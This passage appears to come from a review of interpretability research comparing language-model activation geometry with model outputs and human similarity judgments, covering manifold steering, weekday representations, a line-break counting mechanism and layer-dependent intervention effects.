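The closest approach to the ideal experiment is by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They also used Llama 3.1 8B and compared its activations with its outputs. When the right answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and spreads some of the rest over Thursday and Saturday. The distance between two such sets of probabilities, p and q, is

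d(p, q) = √[½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²],

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one smooth curve through the average activations for the different answers and another through the average outputs. They then measured the distance between every two answers in activation space, both along the curve and in a straight line, and correlated these distances with those along the output curve:

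| Task | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Ordinary RSA with Euclidean distance measures along straight lines, so in the case of ages it would make the relationship between activations and outputs look weak. But the correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, because distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbors. If two curves pass through the letters in the same order, with steps of similar length, distances along them will correlate almost perfectly.

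The steering results are more informative. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved it along a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. On average over the four tasks, the straight path took outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as the curve did.

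Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the output change smoothly. The resulting path followed the activation curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, R² was 0.77 for the path and 0.42 for the line, and for ages it was 0.47 and 0.24.

This is good evidence that the activations implement the model's own space of answers, but it is little evidence about people's space, because Wurgaft and colleagues compared the activations with the model's behavior. They mention that people who get the day wrong most often name a neighboring day, but they didn't compare the model's distances with human data.

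Their results also depend on where they intervened. Layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, where a change in activation translates fairly directly into a change in probabilities. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model around the weekday circle at layer 2, and the output changed in steps. It barely changed while the activation was near one of the days, then changed rapidly as the activation moved toward the next.

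Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the positions between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts but found that stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

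Their steering test included the equal-length controls that the ideal experiment would have. The model completed prompts with an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, no more than a random direction did. A shift of the same length along a separate early-to-late direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

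Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They acknowledge that part of the stepwise pattern comes from the scores for the weekday names, and that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. An RDM of the seven days couldn't distinguish separate states from a continuous circle, because it contains no items between one day and the next.

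People also think of weekdays as discrete, so this result may not carry over to color, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work. Color would allow a clearer test because there are shades between red and orange. If setting the layer to the midpoint between its activations for red and orange doesn't make the network respond as it does to reddish orange, the layer contains separate colors in a humanlike arrangement rather than a color space.

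### Comparing positions in a counting task

Moving one activation doesn't show whether any part of a network compares two positions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mechanism that makes such a comparison. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

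The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions containing this curve and compared the effect with removing the same number of random dimensions. Removing the curve greatly worsened the model's predictions only where a line break came next. In another test, on a line with 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

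The model uses attention heads to estimate how much room is left on the line. Certain heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a fixed offset. The inner product of the count vector and the width vector is then large only when the difference between the count and the width falls within a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

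Here a component responds to the relation between two points, as the stricter version of Shea's condition for exploiting a correspondence requires. However, the study used the true number of characters as its reference and involved no observer's judgments. Gurnee and colleagues note that the features representing the count respond to wider ranges at higher counts, as in biological perception of numbers. A comparison with people's similarity judgments of numbers could test whether the resemblance goes further.

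### The best-matching layer may not be the one to change

Singh and Chopra found that perceptual geometry is usually strongest in the middle layers and then fades. It may seem natural to intervene where the match is best, but the geometry may have little influence there. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tested this with numbers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose hidden states separate numbers sharply where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100. The test shifted activations along the direction that separates the two categories and measured how much the model's confidence in telling numbers apart changed:

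| Layer | Change along the category direction | Average change along ten random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The geometry was close to its strongest at layer 23, but the intervention had less than a tenth of the effect it had at layer 5. The category direction still had 34 times the effect of the random directions there, so beating a random control can be weak evidence that the network uses the geometry.

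This may be because the model has already passed the relevant information to another position in the text by layer 23, so changing the original position comes too late. If so, the geometry at the original position would be left over from an earlier computation, and the model would no longer use it. The test covered only one model, so the layers could differ in others.

A researcher who can't intervene on a network can still test whether people's distances predict what it learns easily. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) used human similarity data as the reference. The distances in every trained image network correlated positively with all three human datasets, at 0.23 to 0.91. But people's distances didn't reliably predict how difficult different pairs were for an artificial word learner. After accounting for differences in meaning, the correlation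 was −0.10 over 61 pairs with one dataset and −0.41 over 32 pairs with another. The second correlation was in the expected direction but no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. With so few pairs, the study can't rule out a moderate effect, but it gives no firm evidence that the learner relied on the distances it shared with people.
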